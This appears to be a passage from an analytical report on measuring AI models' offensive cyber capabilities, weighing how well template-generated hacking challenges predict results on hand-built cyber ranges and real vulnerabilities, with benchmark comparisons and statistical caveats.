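No one seems to have published a correlation between scores on template-generated challenges and scores on real vulnerabilities or hand-built ranges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is a natural place to look for one because it combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, but it doesn't describe any of them as template-generated.

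The closest evidence is mixed. Two models ranked in the same order on RangeBench and on AISI's hand-built range, which could easily be chance. Training on Random-Crypto raised scores on new instances from the same generator, but one of the three trained versions gained almost nothing on picoCTF.

Hand-made tests show that scores on short tasks can mislead. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. If the difference is real, a model's score on short generated challenges may also overstate how well it would do in a long attack.

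Researchers would need many models to measure precisely how scores on generated challenges correlate with success on cyber ranges. With ten models and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. Even a precise correlation could be misleading, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. A mathematics test would probably correlate with success on ranges too. To be useful, generated challenges would have to predict which of two models with similar general ability is better at hacking.

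Agreement between existing measures can also look stronger than it is. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to compare models that anyone can download with the leading closed ones. AISI had estimated a similar gap of 4 to 7 months, but the index includes AISI's own tests, so the two estimates are not independent.

A claim about what criminals could do with a model also needs evidence about people using it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people with AI assistance did not do significantly better at hacking tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers conclude that the AI available by April 2026 makes hacking possible for far more people than the language models of 2025 did. A model's score when it works alone may therefore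 be a poor guide to what a novice can do with it, and the relationship between the two can change within a year.

### What templates leave out and what they isolate

A template's designer usually chooses its weakness in advance, so the solver may not have to search for one. In a real attack, finding the way in can take most of the effort. AgentCyberRange (Liu et al.) notes that public benchmarks often leave out finding exposed services, gaining a first foothold and spreading to other machines.

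These omissions could hide real weaknesses. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges, each on a full virtual machine, and gave partial credit for each stage completed. The best model completed 35% of the stages on average. Models did best on common types of challenge, which a generator is likely to produce, and worst when they had to find something in a nonstandard way or adapt over a long attack. The study excluded expensive models, however, so it doesn't show whether the strongest ones have the same weakness.

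Real networks also have defences, and none of the seven models tested in *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) could get past them. Generators can add some of this realism, as RangeFactory does with extra machines, but the limits of the unix-ctf library suggest that novelty is harder to add.

Realistic tests often can't show why a model succeeded or failed. When a model stops making progress on one of AISI's cyber ranges, the institute can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model lost track of a long attack. Generated challenges that require only that step would help separate the two explanations.

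Evidence from real software is even harder to interpret. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in software from 21 organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that the project also included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

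Tests built from real flaws can also have an unknown maximum score. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60 to 70% of its vulnerabilities can be turned into the required attack, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. A generator that builds each challenge around a known solution avoids this problem, so failure on a sound instance reflects a limit of the agent or its budget.

Generated challenges are easier to repeat. According to Irregular, previously unknown flaws that models happen to find are hard to reproduce and to compare across models. Generated challenges are better suited to tracking a narrow skill over time, such as breaking a known family of ciphers, but testers need other evidence of how much that skill contributes to a real attack.
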